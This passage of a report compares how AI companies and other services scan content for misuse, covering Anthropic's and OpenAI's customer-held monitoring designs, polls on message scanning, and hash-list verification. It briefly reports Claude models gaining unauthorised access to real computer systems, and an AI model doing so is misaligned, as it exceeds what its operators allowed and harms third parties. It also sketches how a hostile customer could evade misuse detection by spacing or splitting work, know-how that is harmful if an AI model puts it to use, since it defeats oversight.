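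These customers mostly accepted the monitoring but objected to a stranger reading the flagged text. Large companies already monitor their own staff for misconduct, and many wanted help monitoring AI agents. This is Anthropic's account, based on more than 100 customers who helped design the replacement. Firms that had taken their business elsewhere were less likely to be among them.

In an August risk report, Anthropic wrote that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it promised to keep offering zero data retention on its most advanced models. The Wall Street Journal read this as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers. Douglas confirmed the next day that Anthropic was working on something similar, and the company announced it on 1 September, twelve weeks after the rule took effect. PYMNTS's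 *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* pointed out that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Gmail's critics, most of whom paid Google nothing, had waited thirteen years for a change.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that works roughly like this:

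1. Software checks each request on its own, as it already did under zero data retention.
2. The prompts and responses stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store them itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.
3. Automated systems examine related interactions together and look for patterns.
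4. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI learns only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides from that whether to act against the customer's account. Its staff cannot open the conversation, even though the software has flagged it.
6. The customer investigates with its own records. If it wants to appeal, or to explain that the activity was legitimate, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text.

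OpenAI makes one exception to zero data retention. If its software flags an image as possible CSAM, the company keeps the image so that a person can review and report it. OpenAI cites its legal duty to report CSAM, but that duty doesn't require it to check images.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and the accounts of its later release describe these steps:

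1. The customer stores its prompts and responses in its own account with a cloud provider, under its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs.
2. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.
3. If they find something, they create a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The customer collects it from its cloud storage or feeds it into the security software it already uses.
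4. The customer's own staff look up the conversations, judge whether the flag is right and decide what to do.

Customers who buy Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or from Google get a variant in which the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data never leaves the provider's systems. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay for their own storage. They can also adopt only parts of it. Review without Anthropic's employees is optional, so a customer can keep its own logs and still leave the review to Anthropic.

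| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or its cloud partner | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or its partner, unless the customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| Who reads a flagged conversation | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer | The customer |
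| What the AI company learns | Whatever its reviewers read | Category and severity | Not stated; flags go to the customer |

The last row matters most because a customer that ignores its alerts still has to deal with OpenAI, which knows how many there were and how serious they were. Anthropic says flags go directly to the customer, but does not say in its announcement whether it also receives a count or a label. It can still stop an individual request because it also runs classifiers while Claude is answering.

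Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention CSAM either. The same reporting law applies to the company, so customers can't be sure that nobody there will see a flagged image.

### What has shipped

Anthropic's system entered public beta in late November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). It works for customers who buy from Anthropic directly or through Amazon or Google. Support for Microsoft's Foundry platform is still to come.

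Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists 30-day retention as the default for all six models of this class, including Fable 5.2, released in November. Headlines announcing that Anthropic had dropped the rule therefore went too far. Eligible organisations may use the Fable models with zero data retention until they move to the new system, but Anthropic can withdraw this permission. As in June, a small company that doesn't qualify can either accept retention or use an older model.

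OpenAI has made its system one half of Private Intelligence, a business package introduced on 29 September. The other half, Private Inference, would run the model inside isolated hardware, so that prompts and responses stay encrypted even during processing. OpenAI began testing it with a few customers on 25 November, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). A Chinese report from the next day, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), described it as an early test version without a published price. OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing for September, but the Chinese report, which described the system from OpenAI's product page, didn't mention one.

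### What outsiders can verify

Both companies say that their employees cannot see the text, but the DeepLearning.AI article objected that their systems still can. To look for patterns, the company's software has to decrypt and read the conversations, wherever they are stored. A customer who holds the keys is protected against curious employees and against a thief who copies the AI company's storage, but not against the company quietly changing what the software looks for. Critics raised the same problem about the list of hashes on Apple's phones, although Apple had planned to publish a fingerprint of its list. The article also pointed out that neither company had published an independent audit or the criteria its software uses to call something unsafe.

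Sanchit Vir Gogia, of the analyst firm Greyhound Research, thought the design was entirely feasible because security teams have worked from derived signals for a generation, but he considered verification the hard part. According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he also said that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without remembering something. Under the new designs, "zero retention" therefore means that the AI company keeps no readable copy, but a copy still exists somewhere. A court can order the customer to hand it over, and hackers can steal it. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs in The New York Times' lawsuit, customers with zero data retention were unaffected because there was nothing to preserve. Nobody has yet tested whether a party suing an AI company could obtain logs that its customers hold.

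Hardware may address part of the objection. With remote attestation, the machine that processes the data sends the customer a signed statement of which program it is running, and the customer can refuse to send anything if the program has changed. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argued in his conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods give stronger guarantees than a written policy. He listed software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because a company has to keep changing its misuse detector as attackers adapt, and customers have to trust a new program after each change.

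An experiment published in November shows why a promise alone gives customers little assurance. HD Moore of the security company Dragos and his team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services, each containing a secret that appeared nowhere else, such as a private link. If anyone later used a secret, the team knew which request had leaked it. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that one AI lab opened links from about two thirds of the prompts marked for zero data retention. McDaniel's employer sells software that keeps secrets out of prompts. Many of the prompts also passed through routers and resellers, where a privacy setting binds only the first company to receive them, so the result is not evidence about customers who deal with OpenAI or Anthropic directly. Those customers could still use the same method. A bank could plant links in its own prompts and see whether anyone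 opens them, although unopened links would not prove that every copy had been deleted.

### When the customer reviews its own flags

Wells Fargo's security chief praised the new arrangement because "our logs stay in a Wells-managed environment under Wells-managed keys". It works better than the 30-day rule when credentials are stolen, because the bank is the victim and wants to catch the thief. The bank can find out in minutes whether an employee was working at three in the morning. It also knows which of its staff test its defences, while an Anthropic reviewer could only guess.

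The difficulty comes when someone other than the customer is harmed. Anthropic reported in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Suppose a customer's agent breaks into another company's database. The people who receive the flag have a reason to close the case quietly, because their employer may have to pay for the damage. Under the June rule, an Anthropic reviewer could have read the conversation. OpenAI would at least learn that a serious alert had occurred. If Anthropic receives no copy of the flag, the break-in may stay unknown to everyone except the company responsible.

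After the Hotmail dispute, Microsoft agreed to refer cases to the police when its own interests were involved. Anthropic's business customers have asked, for good reasons, to handle their own cases instead, but then no outsider would review a case unless the customer invited one.

A customer could also be the attacker. Hackers who set up a company to get access would receive a Safety Case each time the software flagged them, and could work out which methods to avoid. They could also space out their work so that no two steps fell in the same window, for example by taking one step every eight days if the window were seven days. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic has not said how long the window is, which makes this timing harder to plan.

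Both companies limit the risk by choosing which customers qualify for zero data retention, and a large American bank is unlikely to be a front for hackers. The risk grows as more customers qualify. Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude offer zero data retention to their own eligible business customers, and it may know much less about those customers than about a bank it has dealt with for months.

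Separate storage could also hide attacks spread across several customers. If an attacker uses stolen keys from ten companies and does a tenth of the work through each, no single customer's logs contain the full pattern. OpenAI could notice ten similar alerts in one week, but it could not confirm that they were related without the text. Neither company has explained how far its software can connect one customer's data with another's.

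The AI companies will also learn less from their mistakes. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's reviewers could see which flags were wrong and use that to correct the software. Now only the customer sees which flags were wrong, unless it decides to tell the company. Anthropic wrote that human review adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Neither company has published an error rate for these systems. At a bank with 40,000 accounts, a detector that wrongly flagged one account in 10,000 each day would produce four false alarms daily, and one that wrongly flagged one in 100 would produce 400. Staff who receive 400 false alarms a day will soon stop reading them carefully, and the AI company may never find out.

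## What surveys and user behaviour show about acceptance

Anthropic learned what its business customers disliked about the 30-day rule by designing a replacement with more than 100 of them. Ordinary users seldom get such a chance. In disputes over scanning, they are mostly represented by campaigners, lawyers, researchers and politicians, whose views may not be typical. Pollsters have often asked Europeans about scanning for child abuse, with results ranging from 72% against to 87% in favour. They have asked much less about scanning AI conversations.

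### European polls with opposite results

In spring 2021, while the EU was negotiating its first exception for voluntary scanning, YouGov surveyed 10,265 people in ten EU countries. Patrick Breyer, the campaigner who commissioned the survey, reported in his press release *Poll* that 72% opposed searching everyone's messages and 18% supported it.

Two years later the European Commission, which had by then proposed a permanent law, paid for its own survey, for which Ipsos interviewed 26,270 adults across the EU. In Eurobarometer's *Protection of children against online sexual abuse* (2023), 87% supported searching messages for abuse material and grooming, and 83% supported it even for end-to-end encrypted messages. The two polls differed most among the youngest adults. In Breyer's poll 73% of people aged 18 to 24 rejected the searches, while 78% supported them in the Commission's.

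Campaign groups on each side have published polls that favour their own position. *Online Safety Poll* (2023), from the child-protection groups ECPAT and NSPCC, found large majorities for scanning. So did *Strong public support for EU child sexual abuse legislation* (2026), from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline for abuse images. Teenagers rejected scanning in *Poll* (2023), which the EDRi network commissioned with Pirate Party members of the European Parliament.

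| Poll | People asked | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick Breyer, 2021 | 10,265 in 10 countries | "automatic searching of all personal electronic mail and messages of each citizen" | 72% opposed |
| EDRi, 2023 | Over 8,000 aged 13–17 in 13 countries | Internet providers monitoring their communication for "suspicious content" | 66% disapproved |
| Eurobarometer, 2023 | 26,270 adults in 27 countries | Detection in messages "in case of a significant risk" on a specific platform | 87% supported |
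| ECPAT and NSPCC, 2023 | 25,151 adults in 16 countries | Rules making messaging platforms "detect, remove and report" abuse material or grooming | 76% supported |
| IWF, 2025 | 6,004 adults in 3 countries | The proposed EU regulation on child sexual abuse | 85% supported |

Breyer's question and the Commission's described much the same thing, but the Commission's included the condition for a detection order, a significant risk on the service, while Breyer's was closer to describing the effect, a search of everybody's messages. Breyer's respondents answered a year before the Commission published its proposal, so they were judging a general idea with no conditions attached.

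Ipsos first asked how widespread online child abuse was, and mentioned 1.5 million reports of it just before asking about messages. Another question warned that without the new law, detecting abuse in "online exchanges" would become illegal. Patrick Breyer complained that no respondent could have understood that phrase to mean private messages. The phrase is obscure, as he says, but it can't explain the result, because the question about messages named email and chat and drew more support than the law itself (87% compared with 78%).

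In the Commission's survey, 96% of Europeans also said that detecting child abuse is at least as important as online privacy, with 60% putting detection first and 36% rating the two equally important. Only 2% put privacy first, but a campaigner could add the same 36% and report that 38% think privacy is at least as important as detection.

The other polls have similar weaknesses. In the ECPAT and NSPCC survey, 72% were willing to compromise "some degree of their privacy", which people could agree to without deciding how much. The IWF described the regulation as one that could make companies find abuse images on their websites and platforms. It did not mention private messages, the part that governments disagreed about. So the 83% of its German respondents who supported the regulation in November 2025 were not necessarily disagreeing with their government, which had ruled out scanning without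 suspicion a month earlier.

EDRi asked teenagers whether they would feel comfortable being politically active or exploring their sexuality if the authorities could monitor their communication to look for child abuse, and 80% said they would not. The question combined two activities, so anyone uneasy about either one had to answer no. It also described monitoring by the authorities, whereas under the proposal companies would do it.

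Opposition is still considerable. The Central European Digital Media Observatory, a research network on disinformation, surveyed nine countries in early 2026. Its *Chat Control 2.0* (2026) found that six in ten people expected the permanent law to improve online safety, but a fifth, equivalent to more than 30 million adults in those countries, were willing to protest against it. Thousands wrote to politicians in the autumn of 2025, so most of those willing to protest had probably done nothing yet.

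### An experiment in Germany

*Attitudes towards Client-Side Scanning for CSAM, Terrorism, Drug Trafficking, Drug Use* (Geierhaas, Otto and colleagues, 2023) is a more careful study by researchers who had no campaign to support. They surveyed 1,062 German adults from an online panel, chosen to match the population by age, gender and region. They suspected that leading questions and a lack of information about the risks had raised support in Defence for Children – ECPAT Netherlands' *Polling Research Report* (2021), in which 68% of respondents across eight EU countries accepted scanning even if it reduced their privacy somewhat.

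Each participant read six short scenarios in which pre-installed software automatically searched their files. The scenarios varied in three ways:

- The software searched either images or text messages.
- The files were either on the person's own device or in cloud storage.
- Either the police or a private company, such as Google or Apple, investigated anything suspicious.

For each of five crimes, people rated how much they would approve of each scenario if its purpose was to fight that crime. Averaged over the scenarios, approval fell by almost half from the first crime to the last.

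| Crime | Share of answers approving |
|---|---|
| Child abuse | 65.2% |
| Terrorism | 61.2% |
| Drug trafficking | 50.7% |
| Tax evasion | 38.0% |
| Drug use | 33.3% |

Before the scenarios, the researchers warned about a third of the participants that critics see this as mass surveillance, which governments could easily expand and which could get innocent people interrogated. Another third read that it could solve or prevent serious crimes, and the rest read only a neutral description. These texts made almost no difference. Approving answers made up 48% of the total among those who read the warning, 50% among those who read the supporting argument and 51% in the neutral group. The researchers had strengthened both texts after an earlier version with 1,014 people found no effect. In a similar test in the Eurobarometer, the share who wanted a legal duty rose by only about two points after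 Ipsos told people that few companies currently look for abuse.

These results make it hard to argue that people support scanning only because nobody has told them the risks. They also make Breyer's 72% harder to explain, since the German scenarios were almost as blunt as his question and most people still approved of scanning for child abuse. One possible reason for the gap is that the German participants rated scanning for five crimes side by side. Someone who has just rejected scanning for tax evasion may rate scanning for child abuse more favourably to mark the difference.

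Of the 848 people who approved of at least one scenario, 55% still worried that someone would misuse the technology, and only 18% leaned towards having no such worry. About 11% of all participants disapproved of every scenario, and 8% approved of every one. The people who organise protests may come mainly from those who disapproved of every scenario, but most participants would approve of one scanner and reject another.

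In 2021, security experts objected strongly to Apple's plan to move the search from its servers to the phone. The researchers were surprised that participants rated the two almost the same. The odds of a more favourable answer were only 1.06 times as high for a search on the device as for one on the servers, but 1.87 times as high when the police investigated as when a company did. The scenarios did not mention that people can switch off cloud storage, which is the practical difference between the two arrangements. Even so, the experts' main objection seems to have meant little to most Germans.

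One of the researchers had expected most people who understood mass surveillance to oppose it, so any bias in the study's design probably worked against the result. In a poster on the study, Geierhaas and colleagues warned against treating the result as a "carte blanche for surveillance", because the drop in approval for lesser crimes shows the risk of function creep. A scanner that at first looked only for child abuse would have majority support, but would lose it if a government later added drug use.

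### Contextual integrity

The German scenarios drew on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which people first shared it. A patient expects a doctor to show test results to a specialist but can object if the doctor sends them to the patient's employer, even though someone other than the doctor reads them in both cases.

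The theory describes each flow of information by its sender, recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the condition under which it moves, such as confidentiality or consent. Changing any of these creates a new flow that needs its own justification. This would explain why people accepted Gmail's spam filter but objected to its ads.

The polls support part of the theory, since the purpose of the search and the identity of the investigator affected approval in Germany. But the evidence is weak for its most distinctive claim, that the original setting matters. If it does, support for scanning public forums and private messages should differ a lot, because people expect strangers to read their forum posts but not their private messages. In the ECPAT and NSPCC poll, 77% supported compulsory scanning of public spaces and 76% supported it for direct messages. In the Eurobarometer,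 87% supported each. Respondents may have given the same answer to every item on a list, or they may care so much about child abuse that the setting hardly affects their answer.

Confidential settings such as therapy already have exceptions for serious harm, and people may plausibly feel that private messages have one too. One could defend the theory on those grounds, but a theory that fits both a large gap and no gap is not much use for predicting reactions.

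The theory also fits some objections to Apple's plan badly. *When PETs misbehave* (2023), a contextual-integrity analysis of privacy technologies, points out that client-side scanning at first glance prevents a mass flow of information from citizens to the police, since only flagged content is passed on. The critics worried that someone would later change the list of targets, but under a theory about flows, that would be a different flow that has not happened yet.

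Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, argue that AI conversations have no established norms yet. They compare these conversations with confidential counselling, online posts and private messages, and find that each is only partly similar. A counsellor also hears dangerous thoughts, but has a professional duty of confidentiality. Companies also store and monitor online posts, but people write those for others to read. An email provider also keeps private text, but its users are writing to another person.

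Cheon and colleagues therefore start from the rule that a company may use a conversation to answer the user and must justify any other use. They acknowledge that they did not get this rule by asking users. They divide a police referral into five stages: the conversation, software detection, human review, the referral itself and any later use in court. Justifying one stage does not justify the next. Someone could accept Anthropic's referral of the Florida woman and still object to the criminal charge. A useful poll would ask about each stage separately.

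### What people think of checks on AI conversations

Nobody seems to have published such a poll. The closest academic work is an experiment by Tran and colleagues, summarised in *PrivacySIM* (2026), a paper on simulating people's privacy decisions. Tran and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate, from 0 to 100, how appropriate it would be to share chat histories in various situations. The recipients included universities, insurers, hospitals and governments, and the purposes included advertising, assessing mental health and fighting terrorism. Ratings depended heavily on who would receive the chats and why. Asking for consent or removing names raised the ratings, but did not fully make up for a recipient and purpose that people disliked. People's stated concern about privacy in general only weakly predicted their ratings.

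If this holds for safety checks, a clause in the terms of service will not make people comfortable with a referral they would otherwise reject. But sharing a chat history with a government to fight terrorism is only roughly comparable to a company reporting one threatening conversation, and 300 people is a small sample.

The best evidence on police referral comes from a Canadian poll by the Angus Reid Institute (2026), taken in March 2026, a month after the Tumbler Ridge shooting was in the news. Respondents were asked whether the law should require companies like OpenAI to report users' activity to the authorities. About a third (32%) said yes if the activity was "potentially illegal", and 45% said only if it was illegal. In total, 77% wanted some legal duty to report, which goes further than anything OpenAI or Anthropic had promised.

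The word "illegal" makes this hard to interpret. It covers planning a murder, but also buying cannabis in some countries or downloading a pirated film. Respondents were probably thinking of the shooting, and the German results suggest that many would have answered differently about minor offences. The more popular rule might not have helped at Tumbler Ridge, because describing violence to a chatbot is not always a crime. OpenAI had not reported the account because it did not meet the company's threshold of "credible and imminent planning".

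In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (Lavigne, Hayes and colleagues, 2026), a representative survey of 1,454 people, 79% were concerned that chatbots would violate people's privacy. Between 74% and 80% supported each of several safeguards, including parental oversight and limits on data collection. These two safeguards conflict, because software can only alert a parent to a child's distress if it analyses what the child writes. People can want both, but asking about each one separately does not show which they would give up.

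Parental oversight is also a broad term, and someone who supports it may be thinking of time limits. There appears to be no survey on whether adults would accept alerts to relatives, or on how people feel about a company's reviewers reading flagged chats. These gaps matter most because, in practice, almost every police referral and family alert depends on human review.

Surveys also don't show how many people know that software checks their chats. Research on awareness has focused on the use of chats for training. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a UK survey, asked users whether they knew that companies might train chatbots on their data and that they might be able to opt out. *Beyond PII* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which people rarely used chatbots' privacy controls, some thought chatbots worked like search engines,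 and many misunderstood what opting out or deleting a chat would do. People who misunderstand these settings are unlikely to know much about the software that checks their chats, since they can't see it.

Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six American AI companies, and none disclosed the specific facts that lead to a referral or whether the company tells the user afterwards.

### What people do

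People confide in chatbots despite the concern they express. According to DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), about a third of users, and 56% of AI enthusiasts, tell chatbots things they keep from other people. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and so benefits from a high number, but the finding is consistent with OpenAI's figures on how many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT. People may confide in chatbots because they don't care about checks on their conversations, don't know about them, or have nobody else to tell.

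In June 2013, millions of people learned that American intelligence agencies collected data from internet companies. Studies of how their behaviour changed can help show whether people accept monitoring because they don't mind it or because they don't know about it. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the news. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google's public data on search volumes and found that searches fell for terms that their raters thought might get someone into trouble with the US government. People kept using Google and Wikipedia, but some of them avoided certain subjects.

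Neither study could randomly choose who heard the news, so other events may explain part of the change. Both also concern government surveillance, and a person who skips an article on car bombs loses little, while someone who stops telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts may lose the only place where they talk about them. The studies are still better evidence of self-censorship than surveys about what people would do.

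*User Attitudes Toward the Inspection of Encrypted Traffic* (Ruoti, O'Neill and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 1,976 people about systems that intercept and decrypt secure web connections. Employers use these systems for security, and criminals use them for theft. Most respondents saw legitimate uses but wanted notice and a chance to consent. Many said they would react badly if they discovered undisclosed inspection, and some said they would change their behaviour. A small group had already given up expecting any privacy. Experts interviewed for *Mental Models, Expectations and Implications of Client-Side Scanning* (Bhardwaj, Guthoff and colleagues, 2024) expected people to censor themselves if their phones scanned messages, and thought children and teenagers were particularly vulnerable.

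There is little sign that users leave services over scanning. Gmail kept growing despite the protests over its ads and Microsoft's campaign against it, and ChatGPT still had hundreds of millions of weekly users three months after the complaints over police referrals. These totals don't show how many people left, since new users may have replaced them.

Continued use of a chatbot is weak evidence that people approve of its monitoring. Someone who dislikes OpenAI's referrals can't avoid them by moving to Claude, because Anthropic makes them too. The main way to avoid a company's checks is to run a model on one's own computer, which takes some skill and usually means using a weaker model. Businesses had better options in June 2026, and many refused to use Fable 5.

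User numbers would not show self-censorship either, because a person who stays on ChatGPT but stops mentioning their worst thoughts still counts as a weekly user. Penney, Marthews and Tucker used data that Wikipedia and Google publish on what people look up, but researchers outside the AI companies cannot see what people type to a chatbot. OpenAI could publish its estimate of the share of users who show signs of planning suicide for the weeks before and after news of an arrest.

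## Which design choices reduced objections

In most of these disputes the operator redesigned or withdrew the scanner, and objections usually died down afterwards. That alone is weak evidence that a design addressed the objections. Google did what Gmail's critics wanted when it stopped scanning emails for ads. Apple's withdrawal pleased privacy campaigners, but victims of abuse then objected and sued. Facebook's suicide detection met little resistance, probably because few users knew about it.

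| Case | Content it looked for | Who learned of a flag | Could users refuse? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters | New | The user | No | Accepted |
| Hash matching in email and cloud storage | Known images | Reviewers, NCMEC, police | No | Mostly unnoticed |
| Gmail ads | New text | Nobody | No | Critics satisfied when Google stopped |
| Google's image classifier | New images | Reviewers, NCMEC, police | No | Criticism of errors; new appeals process |
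| Apple's photo check | Known images | Reviewers and NCMEC, after 30 matches | Yes, by leaving iCloud Photos | Withdrawn; protest moved to victims |
| Communication Safety | New images | The child, and at first some parents | Yes | Critics satisfied when Apple dropped parent alerts |
| EU voluntary scanning | Known and new | Reviewers, police | No | Lapsed, returned, still in dispute |
| Samaritans Radar | New text | Followers | Nobody asked them | Closed |
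| Facebook's suicide detection | New posts | Reviewers, sometimes police | No | Mostly unnoticed |
| OpenAI's police referrals | New text | Reviewers, police | No | Protest moved from reporting to not reporting |
| OpenAI's trusted contact | New text | Reviewers, then a person the user chose | Yes, off by default | Little protest, but little known |
| Anthropic's customer-held storage | New text | The customer | Yes | Many large customers satisfied |

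Most of these cases differ from one another in several choices at once, so the comparisons below are rough.

### Known items or new content

Google ran hash matching and a classifier on the same users' files, and the two fathers' complaints arose from the classifier. Matching only known images seems to reduce complaints about mistakes. But Apple also planned to match only known images, and it faced one of the largest protests because critics worried about what it might look for later.

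The list itself can contain mistakes. *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end encrypted communications* (Teague and Cohney, 2024) cites Irish police figures showing that more than 10% of the images NCMEC sent them in 2020 were not CSAM. Those referrals probably included images that companies had found without using the list, so the figure is not the list's error rate.

Matching also misses new material, because it works only on content that people share more than once, as *Outside Looking In* (2022), a report on moderating encrypted services, points out. In the first half of 2026, about 13% of Anthropic's reports to NCMEC concerned new material that a classifier had found, and a company that only matched hashes would have sent none of them. With matching alone, Yubo would miss most of what it finds, which is mainly grooming. New images may also matter more than known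 ones, because they are more likely to show a child whom nobody has identified yet.

### What follows a flag

Warning the user without alerting anyone else seems to have reduced objections the most. Apple announced Communication Safety and the photo check on the same day, and both would have run on the phone. Communication Safety warned children, while the photo check would have reported users to NCMEC. Objections to Communication Safety ended once Apple removed its alerts to parents, though critics may also have lost interest because Apple had postponed the photo check by then. A warning doesn't catch offenders, however, and a child can tap past it.

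Google researchers Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues make the same distinction between prevention and reporting in *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023). They argue that blocking or warning works for scams, phishing and malware, where an automatic report would not protect anyone immediately.

A mild response is less suitable when the person in danger is someone other than the user. OpenAI banned the future Tumbler Ridge attacker but told nobody, and the main complaint against it became that it had not reported the attacker. OpenAI then lowered its threshold for calling the police, which addresses that complaint but revives the August 2025 objection to reporting users to the police.

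### Who reviews, and who hears about it

Apple's photo check and Google's image classifier both included human review and still met strong objections, so review alone doesn't satisfy critics. Who employs the reviewers matters more. Microsoft calmed the Hotmail dispute by referring suspected theft of its property to the police instead of judging such cases itself. The change only took away a power that Microsoft said it rarely used.

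Anthropic's business customers asked to review their own flags, and many were content once they could. OpenAI was also offering to take their business, which gave them bargaining power, so the competition may deserve more credit than the design. Customer review weakens detection, because a customer can ignore an alert about harm to somebody else, and Anthropic may never find out which flags were wrong.

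Objections to alerts about people in distress depended on who received them. Samaritans Radar let any follower sign up for alerts, while OpenAI's trusted contact feature alerts someone the user has named. OpenAI's design has drawn much less anger, though few people seem to have heard of it. It also misses users who never name a contact, and clinicians expect many of those at greatest risk to be among them.

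### Notice, refusal and appeal

Announcing a scanner before launch tends to increase objections at first. Google and Apple did this and faced long protests, while scanning that companies mentioned only in their policies went mostly unnoticed. Keeping a scanner secret has a different risk, and Yahoo's own security team mistook its scanner for a break-in. Consulting people early has worked better than announcing a finished design. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on its new storage system, whereas Apple asked for feedback only after it had postponed its plan.

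Publishing too much detail about how detection works can also weaken it. Thomas and colleagues note that even Signal, which otherwise publishes its code, keeps its spam filter secret because spammers would study it and adjust.

Letting users opt out did little to reduce objections to Apple's photo check. Users could avoid the check by turning off iCloud Photos, but critics feared what governments might later require on every phone. Offenders would also have had the most to gain from opting out. An opt-out does much less harm when the scanner protects the person who can switch it off, as with trusted contacts, though some people who need help will still go without it.

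Appeals don't reduce detection because they come after the flag. Google widened its appeals process within months of the fathers' story, but press interest might have faded anyway, so it is hard to say whether the change reduced criticism. Appeals can restore a closed account, and more than one in ten succeeded at Anthropic, but they can't undo a police visit.

### Whose device, and who keeps the data

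Apple designed its scanning to run on the phone so that it would learn less about its users, but security experts objected to this more strongly than they had to scanning on servers. Most participants in the German experiment rated phone and server scanning almost the same. Communication Safety also runs on the phone, but nothing it finds leaves the phone. The experts therefore seem to object to people's own phones being used to report them.

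Checking on the device can also help offenders. If a phone holds a readable list of hashes, they can test pictures against it before sharing them, as *Outside Looking In* warns. Apple's scrambled list would have prevented this, but a modified app could still skip the check.

Letting customers store their own conversations satisfied many large firms, but it makes an attack spread over several customers harder to detect. Consumers don't have this option, and most could not run the storage themselves.

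### A purpose fixed by promise or by law

Promises reduced objections when a company gave up a power completely, as Microsoft did after the Hotmail search. Apple wanted to keep its scanner, and its promise to refuse government demands to expand the scanning persuaded few critics.

The EU's exception has always limited scanning to child abuse and grooming, but the dispute has continued, even though a law is harder to change than a company's policy. Lawmakers can still widen the scope, and in April 2026 big companies apparently kept scanning after the exception had expired. The exclusion of encrypted messages, which Parliament added in July, does seem to have won over some opponents. It did not reduce detection at the time, because companies were not scanning those messages, but it rules out checking them on users' phones later.

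### Apple's plan as a test of privacy engineering

Apple's plan met far more protest than Google's server checks, even though Google's checks let the company read everything. This suggests that good engineering is not enough to prevent objections, but the comparison is imperfect because Apple announced its plan alongside two other features that confused people, while Google's checks had been running for years.

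Confusion can't explain why Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha objected to Apple's system, because the two researchers had designed a similar one themselves. Their paper, *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*, showed how a service could look for known images without learning anything about the rest, and found that the privacy protections added only a limited risk of missed matches. They still urged Apple not to use the technology, according to MacRumors' *University Researchers Who Built a CSAM Scanning System Urge Apple to Not* (2021). They feared that a government could make a service expose people who share banned political speech, and pointed out that the Chinese messaging app WeChat already matches content to find dissident material.

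Apple's engineers resolved the question of what the company would learn about innocent users, but their design also reduced detection, since an account with 29 known images would never have come to Apple's attention. The design did not resolve who would control the list of images. Apple offered to let outsiders check that every phone had the same list, but Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security, noted that this depended on people being able to reverse-engineer Apple's software.

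Apple later wrote that it could not have built the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users", in a letter quoted in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024).

### Checking a list that nobody may see

Mayer and Kulshrestha went on to work on the problem that had worried them. A scanner's operator can't publish the list of hashes, because offenders would use it to test their pictures, and nobody can tell from a scrambled hash what it stands for. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, proposed three checks that work while the list stays secret:

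1. Outside groups certify that they approve the list.
2. The operator proves that a particular lawful picture is not on it.
3. Users eventually learn if the system wrongly matched one of their pictures.

The first check, certification, would strengthen Apple's rule that two child-safety organisations under different governments must supply each hash. Apple would have applied that rule itself. With certification, several organisations could sign the hash list, and a phone could reject any list that lacks their signatures.

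The second check is the most surprising, because it seems to require showing the list. A standard cryptographic proof makes it possible in a design like Apple's, where the operator stores each hash *h* as *h*<sup>*a*</sup> and keeps *a* secret. Suppose journalists fear that the list includes the photo of the man who stood in front of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. Call its hash *w*. When the operator made the list, it also published *g*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *g* is a number everyone knows. It can now answer the journalists:

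1. The operator publishes *w*<sup>*a*</sup>, the scrambled form that this photo would have on the list.
2. It picks a random number *k* and publishes *g*<sup>*k*</sup> and *w*<sup>*k*</sup>.
3. It receives a random number *c* that it could not have predicted, and replies with *s* = *k* + *ca*.
4. Anyone can check that *g*<sup>*s*</sup> = *g*<sup>*k*</sup>(*g*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>*c*</sup> and *w*<sup>*s*</sup> = *w*<sup>*k*</sup>(*w*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>*c*</sup>.
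5. Anyone can then search the published list for *w*<sup>*a*</sup>. If it isn't there, neither is the photo's hash.

Step 4 stops the operator from cheating by scrambling *w* with a different secret. If it did, both equations could hold for at most one value of *c*, which it would have to guess in advance from more possibilities than anyone could try. The reply *s* reveals nothing about *a* because the random *k* hides it.

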